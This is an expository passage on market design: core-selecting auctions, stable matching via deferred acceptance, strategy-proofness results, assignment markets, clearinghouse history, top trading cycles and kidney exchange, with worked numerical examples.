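Goeree and Lien find that, averaged over all values, the nearest-Vickrey rule achieves 98% of the total value and 91% of the revenue that Vickrey payments achieve. Its outcomes are 26% further from the true core than Vickrey outcomes, by a measure that combines the shortfalls of all coalitions. In *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information* (2010), Ausubel and Baranov independently solved the same case and found that the side with the lower total value wins about 16% of the time. These mistakes reduce total value only slightly because they happen when the two sides'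 values are close.

Shading also makes renegotiation possible. A seller who knows the equilibrium can infer a value of 0.6 from a bid of 0.43. In the last two rows, the seller therefore knows that the local bidders would together pay up to 1.20, and has a reason to abandon a sale to the global bidder at 0.86.

### Local bidders with similar values

Independence is a strong assumption for spectrum auctions, because two regional firms planning the same network in different places are likely to have similar values. Ausubel and Baranov therefore assume that the two local values are identical with some probability and independent otherwise, and that the bidders do not know which case applies. The global bidder's value is still independent.

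They compare several payment rules. In this model, the local bidders in the ascending proxy auction split the global bid equally, unless one of them bid less than half of it. In that case, the lower bidder pays its full bid and the other pays the rest. Each cell of the table gives average revenue, followed by the chance that the side with the higher total value wins.

| Payment rule | Independent local values | Identical half the time | Always identical |
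|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | 0.583, 100% | 0.542, 100% | 0.500, 100% |
| Proxy | 0.536, 87% | 0.585, 93% | 0.667, 100% |
| Nearest to Vickrey | 0.533, 84% | 0.520, 84% | 0.519, 83% |
| First price | 0.547, 88% | 0.541, 90% | 0.541, 90% |

The first-price figures are numerical approximations, and the others are exact apart from rounding. Vickrey revenue falls as the local bidders' values become more alike, because both values are then more often high at once, and each local bidder's high bid lowers the other's payment.

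The proxy rule improves when the local bidders' values are similar, because free-riding becomes harder. With independent values, a local bidder with a value below about 0.37 bids zero and hopes the other local bidder will bid enough to win for both. A local bidder with a value close to 1 bids almost its full value, because it is usually the higher of the two, and the higher bidder's own bid does not affect its payment. If the values are similar, a bidder with a low value expects the other's value to be low too, so it has less reason to bid zero.

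When the local values are always identical, honest bidding is an equilibrium under the proxy rule. The local bidders win when their combined value exceeds the global bidder's, and together they pay the global bidder's value, so the outcome is always in the true core. The Vickrey outcome is outside the core whenever the local bidders win, so Goeree and Lien's theorem does not hold without the assumption of independent values.

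This equilibrium is fragile, however. If a local bidder lowers its bid while the other bids honestly, the average saving exactly equals the average loss from winning less often, so it does no better by bidding honestly. In another equilibrium, one local bidder bids honestly and the other bids zero, which lowers revenue and often gives the items to the side that values them less.

The comparison also depends on how strong the local bidders are. Ausubel and Baranov give an example in which local bidders' values are more often high than low, and both the proxy and nearest-Vickrey rules raise more revenue than Vickrey payments at every level of correlation. When low values are more common, the Vickrey advantage grows. Adding a third item and a third local bidder makes free-riding worse, at least under a rule that divides the payment in proportion to bids. Local bidders compete harder when more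 rivals want the same item.

Ausubel and Baranov also argue that the model makes Vickrey payments look better than they should by assuming that each bidder uses one name. If two global bidders compete and either can enter as two local bidders, honest bidding is no longer an equilibrium under Vickrey payments, but it still is under a bidder-optimal core-selecting rule, and the items then go to the bidder who values them most.

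For these reasons, Ausubel and Baranov conclude that regulators may have good grounds to prefer a core-selecting auction, while Goeree and Lien stress that it can do worse than the rule it replaces. Both conclusions fit the calculations, and the choice between the two rules depends on whether the bidders who need to cooperate have similar values and whether outsiders can enter under several names.

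### Bids above value

In the calculations so far, bidders could bid only on packages they want, but a bidder can sometimes gain by overstating the value of a package it does not expect to win.

Suppose the two local bidders bid their true values of 0.6 against a global bid of 1. Under the nearest-Vickrey rule, they pay 0.5 each. If local bidder 1 also bids 1.1 for the pair, although it has no use for the second item, the local bidders still win one item each, because their single-item bids total 1.2. But bidder 2's Vickrey payment rises from 0.4 to 0.5, since without bidder 2 the auctioneer could now collect 1.1. The nearest core payments are then 0.45 for bidder 1 and 0.55 for bidder 2. The extra bid is risky because if bidder 2 had bid only 0.45, bidder 1 would have won the pair and paid 1 for something worth 0.6 to it.

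Ott and Beck (2013), in *Incentives for Overbidding in Minimum-Revenue Core-Selecting Auctions*, show that when bidders know one another's values, every minimum-revenue core-selecting auction has equilibria with overbidding. These equilibria can raise more revenue than those with shading and produce larger differences between the prices bidders pay.

Ott and Beck study one simple setting with private information and independent values, in which bidders mix shading and overbidding. Expected efficiency is higher than when overbidding is not allowed, and expected revenue is higher than with Vickrey payments. Goeree and Lien's 91% is therefore not a general estimate of a core-selecting rule's revenue. Their theorem still holds because it covers every auction and every kind of bid.

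In a second setting, at least one bidder overbids in every equilibrium that uses only undominated strategies. A strategy is undominated if no other strategy always does at least as well and sometimes does better. Nobody shades a bid on a winning package, and the outcome is in the true core. By the theorem, this is possible only if the setting violates one of the theorem's assumptions or the Vickrey outcome is also in the core.

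### Laboratory bidders and Canadian spectrum bids

Laboratory experiments test the assumption that bidders play an equilibrium. In one experiment on the local-local-global model, subjects bid under the first-price, Vickrey, nearest-Vickrey and reference rules. The first-price auction raised the most revenue overall without losing efficiency, and the Vickrey auction performed worst. In the uniform model with independent values, by contrast, equilibrium revenue is higher under the Vickrey rule than under the first-price or nearest-Vickrey rule.

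The subjects did not follow the equilibrium bidding formulas. They often bid above their values under all four rules, and they avoided bids at the edges of the permitted range, where the theory predicts that many low-value local bidders will bid. Some bidding in the Vickrey auction looked collusive, which is plausible because two local bidders who both overbid can win for very little. Subjects also did not default to honest bidding in the core-selecting auctions, unlike those in the experiments that Erdil and Klemperer cite. A designer therefore cannot safely assume either honest or equilibrium bidding.

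Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows their values. Canada, unusually, published the bids from two core-selecting spectrum auctions, which raised 5.27 billion Canadian dollars in 2014 and 755 million in 2015. Anyone can use these bids to confirm that the payments were in the reported core, but the auction rules already guaranteed that. If losing companies shaded their bids, the true core may have required higher payments. If some companies bid above their values for packages they did not expect to win, the true core may have allowed lower payments.

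## Stable matchings as core allocations

A blocking coalition in an auction can be large, because the seller may need several bidders to put together a better deal. The core is much easier to check in a *two-sided matching market*, such as one that matches doctors with hospitals, because the designer only has to check individuals and pairs.

### Why only pairs matter

Suppose each hospital has one post and each doctor takes at most one. Doctors and hospitals rank each other without ties, and anyone may prefer being unmatched to some possible partners. Each post has a fixed salary, so players cannot transfer payoff. A coalition can achieve any matching among its own members.

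A matching is *stable* if nobody would rather be unmatched than keep their partner, and no doctor and hospital prefer each other to what they have. Roth (2007) notes in the survey *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* that the stable matchings are exactly the core.

A matching is unstable if an individual or a pair would gain by leaving it. Individuals and pairs are coalitions, so an unstable matching is outside the core. Conversely, a matching outside the core is unstable. If a larger coalition can rematch its members so that all of them gain, each member ends up either unmatched or with a new partner who also gains. An unmatched member could have gained by leaving without the rest of the coalition, and so could a new pair.

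This also holds for the stricter version of the core, in which a coalition blocks if at least one member gains and none loses. When a member gains from a new partner, that partner's match changes too, and because there are no ties, a partner who does not lose must also gain.

### Deferred acceptance

Every such market has a stable matching. Gale and Shapley (2013) prove this in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper, by giving a procedure for finding one, called *deferred acceptance*. In each round, every doctor without a provisional post applies to their favourite hospital among those that have not yet rejected them. Each hospital provisionally holds its best acceptable applicant so far and rejects the others. When the applications stop, each hospital hires the doctor it is holding.

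The following rankings are adapted from an example in Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Lake | City | Hill |
| Lee | City | Lake | Hill |
| Max | City | Lake | Hill |
| City Hospital | Kim | Lee | Max |
| Lake Hospital | Max | Kim | Lee |
| Hill Hospital | Kim | Lee | Max |

The procedure takes five rounds.

| Round | Applications | City holds | Lake holds | Hill holds |
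|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kim to Lake, Lee and Max to City | Lee | Kim | Nobody |
| 2 | Max to Lake | Lee | Max | Nobody |
| 3 | Kim to City | Kim | Max | Nobody |
| 4 | Lee to Lake | Kim | Max | Nobody |
| 5 | Lee to Hill | Kim | Max | Lee |

The procedure always ends because no doctor applies to the same hospital twice. With n doctors and n hospitals, it takes at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds.

To see that the result is stable, suppose Lee is matched to Hill but would rather work at City. Lee must have applied to City, and City must have rejected Lee for somebody it preferred. A hospital replaces the doctor it is holding only with one it prefers, so City also prefers its final doctor to Lee. The same reasoning applies to every doctor and every hospital that doctor prefers to their own match.

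If the doctors apply, each of them also gets the best hospital they could have in any stable matching. Call a hospital *possible* for a doctor if some stable matching pairs them. Suppose a possible hospital rejects a doctor, and let the first such rejection be hospital H rejecting doctor d for doctor e. No hospital possible for e has rejected e yet, so e prefers H to every other hospital possible for e. In a stable matching that paired d with H, e would be worse off than at H, and H would prefer e to d. Then e and H would block the matching, so H was not possible for d.

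The best stable matching for the doctors is the worst one for the hospitals. Suppose Ida prefers North Hospital to South and Jon prefers South to North, while North prefers Jon and South prefers Ida. There are two stable matchings. If the doctors apply, Ida goes to North and Jon to South, so both doctors get their first choice. If the hospitals make the offers, Ida goes to South and Jon to North, so both hospitals get their first choice.

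A designer can therefore favour one side by choosing which side applies. This choice does not affect who gets a partner, because the same people are unmatched in every stable matching. When hospitals have several posts and rank groups of doctors consistently with their rankings of individuals, a hospital with a vacancy in one stable matching gets exactly the same doctors in all of them. Roth reports that this result settled a question about rural American hospitals, which often cannot fill their posts, by showing that no algorithm that produces stable matchings can give them more doctors.

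### What misreporting can achieve

Roth (1982) proved that no rule that always picks a stable matching is strategy-proof for both sides. Ida and Jon's market shows this. If everyone reports honestly, the rule must choose one of the two stable matchings. If it chooses the doctors' favourite, North can report that Ida is unacceptable. Then the only stable matching sends Jon to North and Ida to South, so North gets its first choice by lying. If the rule chooses the hospitals' favourite, either doctor can gain in the same way.

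Stability is what causes the conflict. A serial dictatorship of the doctors, which ignores the hospitals' rankings, is strategy-proof for everyone.

When doctors apply under deferred acceptance, no doctor can gain by submitting a false ranking. Dubins and Freedman (1981) proved this in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, and Roth proved it independently. Dubins and Freedman also proved that several doctors who lie together cannot all gain, so the rule is weakly group strategy-proof for doctors.

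Dubins and Freedman's proof uses the fact that the order of applications does not affect the result. Suppose there are equal numbers of doctors and hospitals, everyone is acceptable, and Max is the only liar. Max can then apply after all the others have settled.

1. One hospital has no applications yet, and the procedure ends as soon as it gets one.
2. More applications can only raise the standard that each hospital demands. If Max applies to extra hospitals, everything that would have happened without those applications therefore still happens.
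3. Suppose Max gets his fifth choice by reporting honestly. His first four choices must all have rejected him before the last hospital received an application.
4. Suppose a false list would get him one of those four. By step 2, he can delete any hospital on the list that he likes less than this one, and it still will not reject him.
5. The shortened list contains only hospitals among his first four choices. When he is honest he applies to all of them, so by step 2 the last hospital receives its application before all four have rejected him. This contradicts step 3.

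The proof for a group of liars makes the same comparison with several doctors waiting outside.

However, strong group strategy-proofness fails. In the market with Kim, Lee and Max, Lee ends up at Hill but first applies to City, so Max loses that post. Max then displaces Kim at Lake, and Kim displaces Lee at City. If Lee lists only Hill, Lee still gets Hill, and Kim and Max get their first choices, Lake and City. Dubins and Freedman had expected that a liar could gain only if another liar lost, until David Gale sent them a counterexample of this kind. Huang (2005), in *How Hard is it to Cheat in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm?*, generalized this into a strategy in which some of the liars get better partners and no other man does worse.

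Because of Lee's favour, City gets its third choice instead of its first, and Lake gets its second instead of its first. The new matching is in the core under the reported preferences but not under the true ones, because Lee and City prefer each other to their assigned matches. As Roth points out, even the weak guarantee fails if doctors can pay one another, since Max could give Lee a penny for the favour.

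Still, Gabrielle Demange, Gale and Marilda Sotomayor proved in 1987 that if any coalition misreports its preferences, even one drawn from both sides, every matching that is stable for the reports leaves at least one member no better off than in some truly stable matching. When the doctors apply, a group of hospitals can often get its best stable matching by misreporting, but its members cannot all do better than that.

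Hospitals can misreport their preferences by shortening their lists, much as bidders in core-selecting auctions subtract the same amount from every bid. Day and Milgrom point out that, for any stable matching, a single set of shortened lists is an equilibrium of every stable matching rule. In these lists, each participant ranks honestly but marks anyone worse than their partner in that matching as unacceptable.

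Opportunities to gain by lying about preferences seem to be rare in large markets. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson studied the American clearinghouse for new doctors, which had more than 20,000 posts, and found that switching which side proposes changed whether a post was filled in only about one case in 100,000. Most applicants listed 15 hospital programmes or fewer. When lists stay short as a market grows, few people have more than one possible partner across the stable matchings, so few can gain by lying.

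### Houses, buyers and prices

If partners can pay each other, a core allocation must also specify prices. In the housing market from the first section, suppose buyer A values house 1 at 8 and house 2 at 5, while buyer B values them at 7 and 2. The sellers place no value on keeping the houses. Both buyers prefer house 1. The total value is 10 if A gets house 1 and B gets house 2, but 12 if B gets house 1 and A gets house 2, so the core contains only the second assignment.

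Again, only individuals and pairs matter. A larger coalition can do no better than split into buyer-seller pairs, so if every pair receives at least what it could create, every coalition does. For prices p₁ and p₂, buyer A must not prefer to buy house 1, and buyer B must not prefer to buy house 2:

5 − p₂ ≥ 8 − p₁ and 7 − p₁ ≥ 2 − p₂.

House 1 must therefore cost between 3 and 5 more than house 2. Neither price can be negative, and B will pay at most 7.

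| Core prices | House 1 | House 2 | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Highest | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Both buyers do best at the lowest core prices and both sellers at the highest, just as one stable matching was best for all the doctors. Shapley and Shubik proved that the core of every such market has one point that is best for all buyers and another that is best for all sellers, and that no two points of the core are further apart. Buyers compete with one another for houses, but within the core they share an interest in low prices.

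Their proof that the core is non-empty uses a linear program that lets buyers take fractions of houses. The fractions sold of each house can add up to at most one, as can the fractions each buyer takes. In a two-sided market, any such plan is a weighted average of plans that assign whole houses, so dividing the houses cannot raise the total above 12. By duality, 12 is also the smallest total payoff that gives every buyer-seller pair at least the value it could create, so the core is non-empty.

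The lowest core prices are the Vickrey payments. Without B, buyer A would get a house worth 8 instead of 5, so B pays 3. Without A, buyer B would still get house 1, so A pays nothing. Núñez and Rafels, in *A Survey on Assignment Markets*, credit Demange and Herman Leonard with proving that a single core outcome gives every buyer their marginal contribution. A rule that charges these prices is therefore strategy-proof for buyers, although sellers may gain by exaggerating what their houses are worth to them.

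Roughgarden (2014), in *Unit-Demand Bidders and Walrasian Equilibria*, explains why these payments work as prices. The Vickrey price of a house equals the amount that a second copy of it would add to the total value. A copy of house 1 would let A have one too, which raises the total from 12 to 15, so its price is 3. A copy of house 2 would add nothing. Now suppose a buyer has house j at price pⱼ and considers house k. If somebody copied house k, this buyer could take the copy and leave house j for the others. The buyer's own value would change by (value of k) − (value of j), and the others would gain pⱼ, because that is what the buyer's presence was costing them. The copy adds at least this much, so

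pₖ ≥ (value of k) − (value of j) + pⱼ.

Rearranged, this means that the buyer gains at least as much from house j at its price as from house k.

Core prices do not rule out every profitable arrangement among buyers. Shapley and Shubik discuss a horse market invented by Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, with eight sellers and ten buyers. Five horses are sold at a common price between $21 and $21.50. The fifth-strongest buyer values a horse at $22 and so gains at most $1. If that buyer stayed at home, the price range would fall to between $20 and $21. The four stronger buyers might gladly pay 50 cents each to keep that buyer at home. The core does not rule this out, for the same reason it does not rule out a bidding ring.

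### Buyers with hard budget limits

Buyers of houses or spectrum often cannot pay what a purchase is worth to them. *Core-Stability in Assignment Markets with Financially Constrained Buyers* (Batziou, Bichler and Fichtl, 2022) studies markets in which each buyer wants one item and has a fixed spending limit. With these limits, the core is still non-empty but loses most of its other properties.

Suppose two buyers value an item at 6 and 10, and each can spend only 1. Either buyer can get the item at a price of 1 in a core outcome, because the other wants it at that price but cannot offer the seller more. Core outcomes can therefore differ in total value, which is impossible without spending limits. The price also does not balance supply and demand, since two buyers want one item. The linear program fails too, because it would set a price between 6 and 10, which neither buyer can pay.

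When buyers have spending limits, strategy-proofness also fails for every rule that always picks a core outcome. Suppose three buyers value each of two items at 10, and each has a limit of 1. In the core, two of them buy at a price of 1 and the third gets nothing. If the third claims a limit of 2, any core outcome must give that buyer an item, since the buyer could otherwise outbid someone. Both items still sell for 1, because the other buyers cannot pay more than 1 and the third would not pay more for one item than the other costs. The false report therefore raises the third buyer's payoff from 0 to 9.

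Batziou and colleagues also prove that finding the core outcome with the highest total value is NP-hard, even for an auctioneer who knows every value and limit. They propose an auction that raises prices on items in excess demand and bars a buyer from an item when the buyer reaches their limit. If the auction never has to choose which buyer to exclude, it ends at the core outcome with the highest total value. Otherwise, a wrong exclusion can lower the total, and the auctioneer cannot tell from the buyers' demands which exclusion is right.

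### Markets without a stable matching

Gale and Shapley showed that the guarantee that a stable matching exists depends on having two sides. Suppose four students have to share two rooms. Student 1's favourite roommate is 2, student 2's is 3, student 3's is 1, and all three rank student 4 last. Whoever shares with student 4 is another student's favourite, and those two students would rather share with each other than with their assigned roommates, so no arrangement is stable.

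The problem comes from the odd cycle formed by students 1, 2 and 3. In the terms of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, each of the three pairs could live together half the time, but no arrangement of full-time pairs does as well. Two-sided markets have no odd cycles. Hernán Abeledo and Garth Isaak proved that if a stable matching exists for every possible set of preferences, the eligible pairs must come from a two-sided market.

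Couples who look for jobs together cause a different problem. In an example by Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn that Roth reproduces, Sam and Tess will move only if Sam gets a job at City and Tess gets one at Lake. Uma is single and prefers City to Lake. City prefers Sam to Uma, and Lake prefers Uma to Tess.

- If the couple has both jobs, Uma has none, and Uma and Lake block.
- If Uma works at City, the couple and the two hospitals block together.
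- If Uma works at Lake or nowhere, City has a vacancy, and Uma and City block.

No stable matching remains. In the second case the blocking coalition has four members, so checking pairs is no longer enough. Deciding whether a market with couples has a stable matching is NP-hard.

The core can also be empty when firms need workers in combination, even if wages can adjust. Suppose firm F earns 10 with two particular workers and nothing with only one of them. Firm G has one vacancy and would earn 7 with either worker. Total earnings are highest, at 10, when both workers go to F. Firm G adds nothing to this total, so it would earn nothing in any core allocation. Each worker must then receive at least 7, or that worker and G could do better together. The two wages would add up to at least 14, but F earns only 10, so the core is empty.

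In 1982, Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford showed that the core is nonempty if every firm's demand satisfies the gross-substitutes condition from the section on Vickrey payments, with workers in place of goods and wages in place of prices. Firm F violates this condition because it stops wanting one worker if the other's wage rises too high.

Kelso and Crawford's procedure is deferred acceptance with wages. Firms make offers at low wages, workers hold their best offer and reject the rest, and a firm has to raise its offer to win back a worker who rejected it. A firm may never withdraw an offer that a worker is holding, and under gross substitutes no firm wants to. Without gross substitutes, a firm could regret an offer after another worker rejects the firm, and the worker holding that offer may already have turned down another firm.

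If firm F instead earned 5 from each worker separately, the procedure would raise both wages to 5. Each firm would then hire one worker, F would earn nothing and G would earn 2. No group could block this outcome, since F and the two workers together receive exactly the 10 they could create. The condition guarantees a stable matching, but markets that violate it often have one too.

### Clearinghouses that lasted and clearinghouses that failed

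From 1900 to 1945, American hospitals competed for new doctors by hiring them earlier and earlier, until offers came almost two years before graduation. Medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a set date. Hospitals responded with offers that expired almost at once, and many people broke agreements. In the early 1950s the profession set up a central clearinghouse, where doctors and hospitals submitted rankings and an algorithm matched them. Roth discovered in 1984 that the algorithm used since 1952 was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers.

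After similar problems in Britain in the 1960s, a Royal Commission recommended clearinghouses on the American model. The American medical literature did not describe the algorithm in detail, so each region of the National Health Service devised its own. Roth found that the regions largely abandoned the unstable algorithms but kept the stable ones.

The regions also differed in other ways, so John Kagel and Roth studied the question in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. They set up markets in which congestion led participants to match wastefully early, then introduced either a stable clearinghouse or an unstable one of the kind that had failed in Britain. The results agreed with what had happened in the real markets. Day and Milgrom cite both kinds of evidence for the view that stable rules stay in use long after markets have dropped unstable ones.

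This evidence does not fully separate the effect of stability from the effect of making honest reporting safe. The American organisers first proposed an algorithm that was unstable and also made honest rankings risky for students, and they replaced it just before the launch. Participants may abandon such a system because they fear reporting honestly, even if few of them could find a better partner outside it.

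Stability may also matter less when participants have no way to rematch. Boston's public schools, for example, do not choose their pupils. The city adopted deferred acceptance in 2005–06 mainly so that families could safely state their true preferences, because its old system had penalised them for doing so. New York, where schools do take an active part in admissions, had adopted deferred acceptance two years earlier.

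In theory, couples could have made the American clearinghouse unworkable, since more than a thousand people a year enter as part of a couple. Roth and Peranson redesigned its algorithm so that couples could rank pairs of jobs, and the clearinghouse has used it since 1998. The new algorithm starts with applications by doctors, then deals one at a time with the blocking groups that couples create. More than three dozen other clearinghouses adopted it. Roth knew of fewer than six times in the ten years to 2007 when any of them failed to find a stable matching.

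A stable clearinghouse can still fail. American hospitals filled their gastroenterology training posts through one from 1986, but it collapsed in the 1990s, and employers returned to hiring up to two years ahead. Most programmes wanted to go back to hiring later but feared that competitors would keep hiring early. The clearinghouse restarted in 2006 after the professional organisations agreed that applicants who had accepted an early offer could change their minds and enter it.

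## Exchange of owned goods and cores with one allocation

Two-sided markets often have several core allocations, and whichever one the designer picks, someone may be able to get a better one by lying about their preferences. When people swap goods they already own, the core may contain a single allocation, which removes this reason to lie.

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced the simplest case in 1974. Each person owns one house and ranks all the houses without ties, and no money changes hands. A coalition can redistribute only its own members' houses. The results below mostly concern the *strict core*, where a coalition blocks an allocation if redistributing its members' houses would make at least one member better off and none worse off.

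### Top trading cycles

Shapley and Scarf credit David Gale with a procedure called *top trading cycles*. Each owner points to the owner of their favourite remaining house, possibly themselves. At least one cycle forms, because following the pointing from owner to owner eventually leads back to someone already visited. Everyone in a cycle takes the house of the owner they point to and leaves. The others then point again.

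Suppose there are four owners. The table stops at each owner's own house, because nobody would accept a worse one.

| Owner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | House 2 | House 1 | |
| 2 | House 1 | House 4 | House 2 |
| 3 | House 1 | House 4 | House 3 |
| 4 | House 3 | House 4 | |

In the first round, owners 1 and 2 point to each other, owner 3 points to owner 1, and owner 4 points to owner 3. Owners 1 and 2 swap houses and leave. House 1 is gone, so owner 3 now points to owner 4. Owner 4 still points to owner 3, so they swap too.

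No coalition can block this result. Only owner 3 did not get their first choice, so a blocking coalition would have to give house 1 to owner 3. It would need owner 1 as a member, and because owner 1 must still get house 2, it would also need owner 2. But owner 2 would then lose house 1. The same argument works for any number of owners. Coalition members who left in the first round must keep their new houses, so their whole cycle must be in the coalition, and its members take all of the cycle's houses. Members who left in the second round then cannot get anything better, and the same reasoning applies to each later round.

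### Why there is only one

Alvin Roth and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1977 that the strict core contains no other allocation. Any different allocation has a first cycle in which somebody gets a different house from the one the procedure gives them. Everyone in earlier cycles gets the same house under both allocations, so the procedure gives each member of this cycle the best house left. Under the different allocation, at least one member therefore does worse and none does better. The members own all the houses in their cycle, so they can block that allocation by leaving and trading as the procedure prescribes.

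The same allocation would result if people bought houses at market prices. Suppose houses 1 and 2 cost two tokens each, houses 3 and 4 cost one, and owners can spend only the price of their own house. Owner 3 cannot afford house 1, so they buy house 4. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that the core allocation is always the only one that such prices can support.

The core can be larger if every member of a blocking coalition has to gain. Suppose owner 1 gets house 2, owner 2 gets house 4, owner 3 gets house 1 and owner 4 gets house 3. Owners 1 and 2 block this allocation under the strict core's definition, since swapping their original houses would make owner 2 better off and leave owner 1 no worse off. The allocation is still in the ordinary core, because only owner 2 can gain, and owner 2 acting alone could only get house 2, which is no better for them than house 4.

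Ties can make the strict core empty. Suppose owners 1 and 3 both want house 2, and owner 2 likes houses 1 and 3 equally and prefers both to house 2. If owner 2 trades with owner 1 or owner 3, the other can offer owner 2 an equally good swap. *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences* shows that breaking ties arbitrarily and running top trading cycles still gives an allocation in the ordinary core. However, when owners may have ties, no efficient rule is strongly group strategy-proof, a result that *Top Trading Cycles with Indifferences under Matroid Constraints* (2026) credits to Ahmad.

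### Why lying does not help

Roth proved in 1982 that top trading cycles is strategy-proof. Every house that an owner prefers to the one they receive was traded in an earlier cycle. The owners in those cycles were pointing at one another, so they would have made the same trades whatever this owner reported.

The same reasoning gives weak group strategy-proofness. If a coalition lies, the first member who would leave under honest reports cannot gain, because the earlier cycles contain no liars and form as before.

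Strong group strategy-proofness is a little harder to prove. *Group Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods* (Sandholtz and Tai, 2024) gives the following proof.

1. Suppose a coalition lies. Replace each member's list with one that puts the house they end up with first and is otherwise honest. The result stays the same.
2. Go through the cycles that form under honest reports, in order. If all of them still form, nobody has gained.
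3. Otherwise, look at the first one that does not form. Somebody in it is pointing at a different house that is still available. Honest owners would not do this, so it must be a coalition member pointing at the house they end up with.
4. That member truly prefers the house from the broken cycle, so the member loses.

Charles Bird published the first proof of group strategy-proofness in 1984, but Sandholtz and Tai found an error in it. Bird claimed that owners can get a better house only if somebody from an earlier cycle asks for a house from a later one. Suppose owner 2's true favourite in the example is house 3 instead. With honest reports, owners 1, 2 and 3 trade in a cycle and get their first choices, and owner 4 keeps house 4. If owner 2 claims to want house 1 most, owners 1 and 2 swap, and owner 4 gets house 3. Owner 4 therefore gains even though owner 2 asked for a house in the same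 cycle, not a later one. The theorem still holds because owner 2 loses by lying, although owner 4 might be willing to pay for the lie.

### The only rule with three properties

Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that top trading cycles is the only rule for these markets that is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. A rule is *efficient* if no other allocation would help somebody without hurting anybody, and *individually rational* if nobody ends up with a house they like less than their own. Dropping any one of the three conditions allows other rules. A serial dictatorship is efficient and strategy-proof but can give an owner a house they like less than their own, while a rule that never trades is individually rational and strategy-proof but not efficient. None of the three conditions refers to coalitions of two or three people, yet the only rule that meets them all always selects the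 core allocation.

In *Coalition Strategy-Proofness and Monotonicity in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, Takamiya (2000) replaces efficiency, for strongly group strategy-proof rules, with the much weaker requirement that every allocation results from some set of reports. If such a rule gave an inefficient allocation, all the owners could jointly submit the reports that lead to a better one.

Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, weaken the condition on groups. A group's false report is an *obvious group manipulation* if it improves the best or the worst results the group could face across all possible reports by others. With at least three owners, top trading cycles is the only individually rational rule that avoids such manipulations and never leaves two people who would both gain by swapping their new houses. The corresponding condition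 for individuals does not single out a rule, because every individually rational rule that leaves no such pair meets it.

### What honesty requires of the core

Top trading cycles is one example of a general connection between honest reporting and the core. *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores* (Sonmez, 1999) studies a broad class of problems in which people own indivisible things and only some reallocations are feasible. A core is *essentially single-valued* if it is non-empty and everyone is indifferent between any two allocations in it. Sonmez proved that if some rule is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof, then whenever the strict core is non-empty, it is essentially single-valued and the rule picks an allocation in it.

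To see why, take any core allocation *a* and suppose everyone moves "keep what I own" up to just below *a* in their ranking. This resembles the shortened lists that hospitals can submit under deferred acceptance.

1. Suppose the rule now picks some allocation *b*. The people who trade in *b* trade only among themselves. They prefer *b* to what they own, and nothing ranks between that and *a*, so they like *b* at least as much as *a*. If any of them liked it more, they would block *a*. Since *b* is efficient, everyone must therefore be indifferent between *a* and *b*.
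2. Let people return to their true rankings one at a time. Strategy-proofness means that each person still gets something exactly as good as *a*, because otherwise they would gain by reporting the other ranking. Efficiency and individual rationality then keep everyone else at *a* too.
3. When everyone is honest, the rule therefore gives each person something as good as *a*. The same is true for any other core allocation, so everyone must be indifferent between all of them.

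The proof assumes that the set of possible rankings includes the modified ones and that nobody is indifferent between trading and not trading. *Strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores revisited* (Ehlers, 2018) extends the theorem to people who care about what others receive. It uses a version of the core in which everyone outside a blocking coalition goes back to what they owned.

Marriage markets cannot have such a rule because Ida and Jon's market in the previous section has two stable matchings, and none of the four participants is indifferent between them. Sonmez's theorem therefore extends Roth's result about stable rules to unstable rules, except those that are wasteful or force partners on people who would rather stay single. José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà had proved this extension separately in 1994.

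The same problem arises as soon as one trader owns two things. Suppose Ann owns two paintings, one of them a landscape, and Ben owns a sculpture. Ann would trade either painting for the sculpture but would rather keep the landscape. Ben would accept either painting but prefers the landscape. Both swaps are in the core. If the rule gives Ben the landscape, Ann can claim that she would never part with it, and if it gives him the other painting, Ben can claim that he wants only the landscape.

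### When a single core allocation is enough

Sonmez also gives a partial converse. Suppose the core is essentially single-valued and *externally stable*, meaning that for every allocation outside the core, some coalition can block it by moving to one in the core. Then any rule that picks from the core is weakly group strategy-proof.

Suppose a group lies and all its members gain. The new allocation is outside the true core, because everyone is indifferent among the allocations in that core. By external stability, some coalition can block the new allocation by moving to an allocation in the true core. The liars all prefer the new allocation, so none of them belongs to this coalition. Its members therefore reported honestly, and the coalition also blocks the new allocation under the reported preferences. This is a contradiction, because the rule picks from the core for those preferences. In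 the housing market, the proof that the core contains only one allocation also shows that it is externally stable.

Takamiya's *On strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores* (2003) replaces external stability with a condition on preferences. Roughly, for any two rankings a person might have, the person could also have a mixture of them. If people care only about their own goods and may rank them in any strict order, a core with one allocation makes the rule strongly group strategy-proof. Without the condition, a person may gain by misreporting even when the core has one allocation. In Takamiya's counterexample, one person has only two possible rankings. By reporting the false one, they claim that the true core allocation is worse for them than not trading, and the core under the reported rankings then contains only an allocation they truly prefer.

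### Hospitals that match their own patients first

Kidney exchange resembles the housing market. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible brings that donor's kidney to the exchange, much as an owner brings a house. Almost every country forbids payment for kidneys. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time so that no pair gives a kidney without receiving one. This usually limits cycles to three pairs. Chains that begin with an *altruistic donor*, who gives a kidney without asking for one in return, can be longer.

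But the hospital usually decides which pairs to enrol, and it may have many. Suppose hospital A could arrange a three-way exchange among its own three pairs. Alternatively, two of those pairs could each join a three-way exchange with two pairs from elsewhere, for six transplants in total. Hospital A would then treat two of its patients instead of three, so it does better to keep its pairs, which leaves the four outside pairs without transplants. In the worst cases, as *Opting Into Optimal Matchings* (2016) points out, the largest plan can have twice as many transplants as the only plan that gives every hospital at least as many as it could arrange alone.

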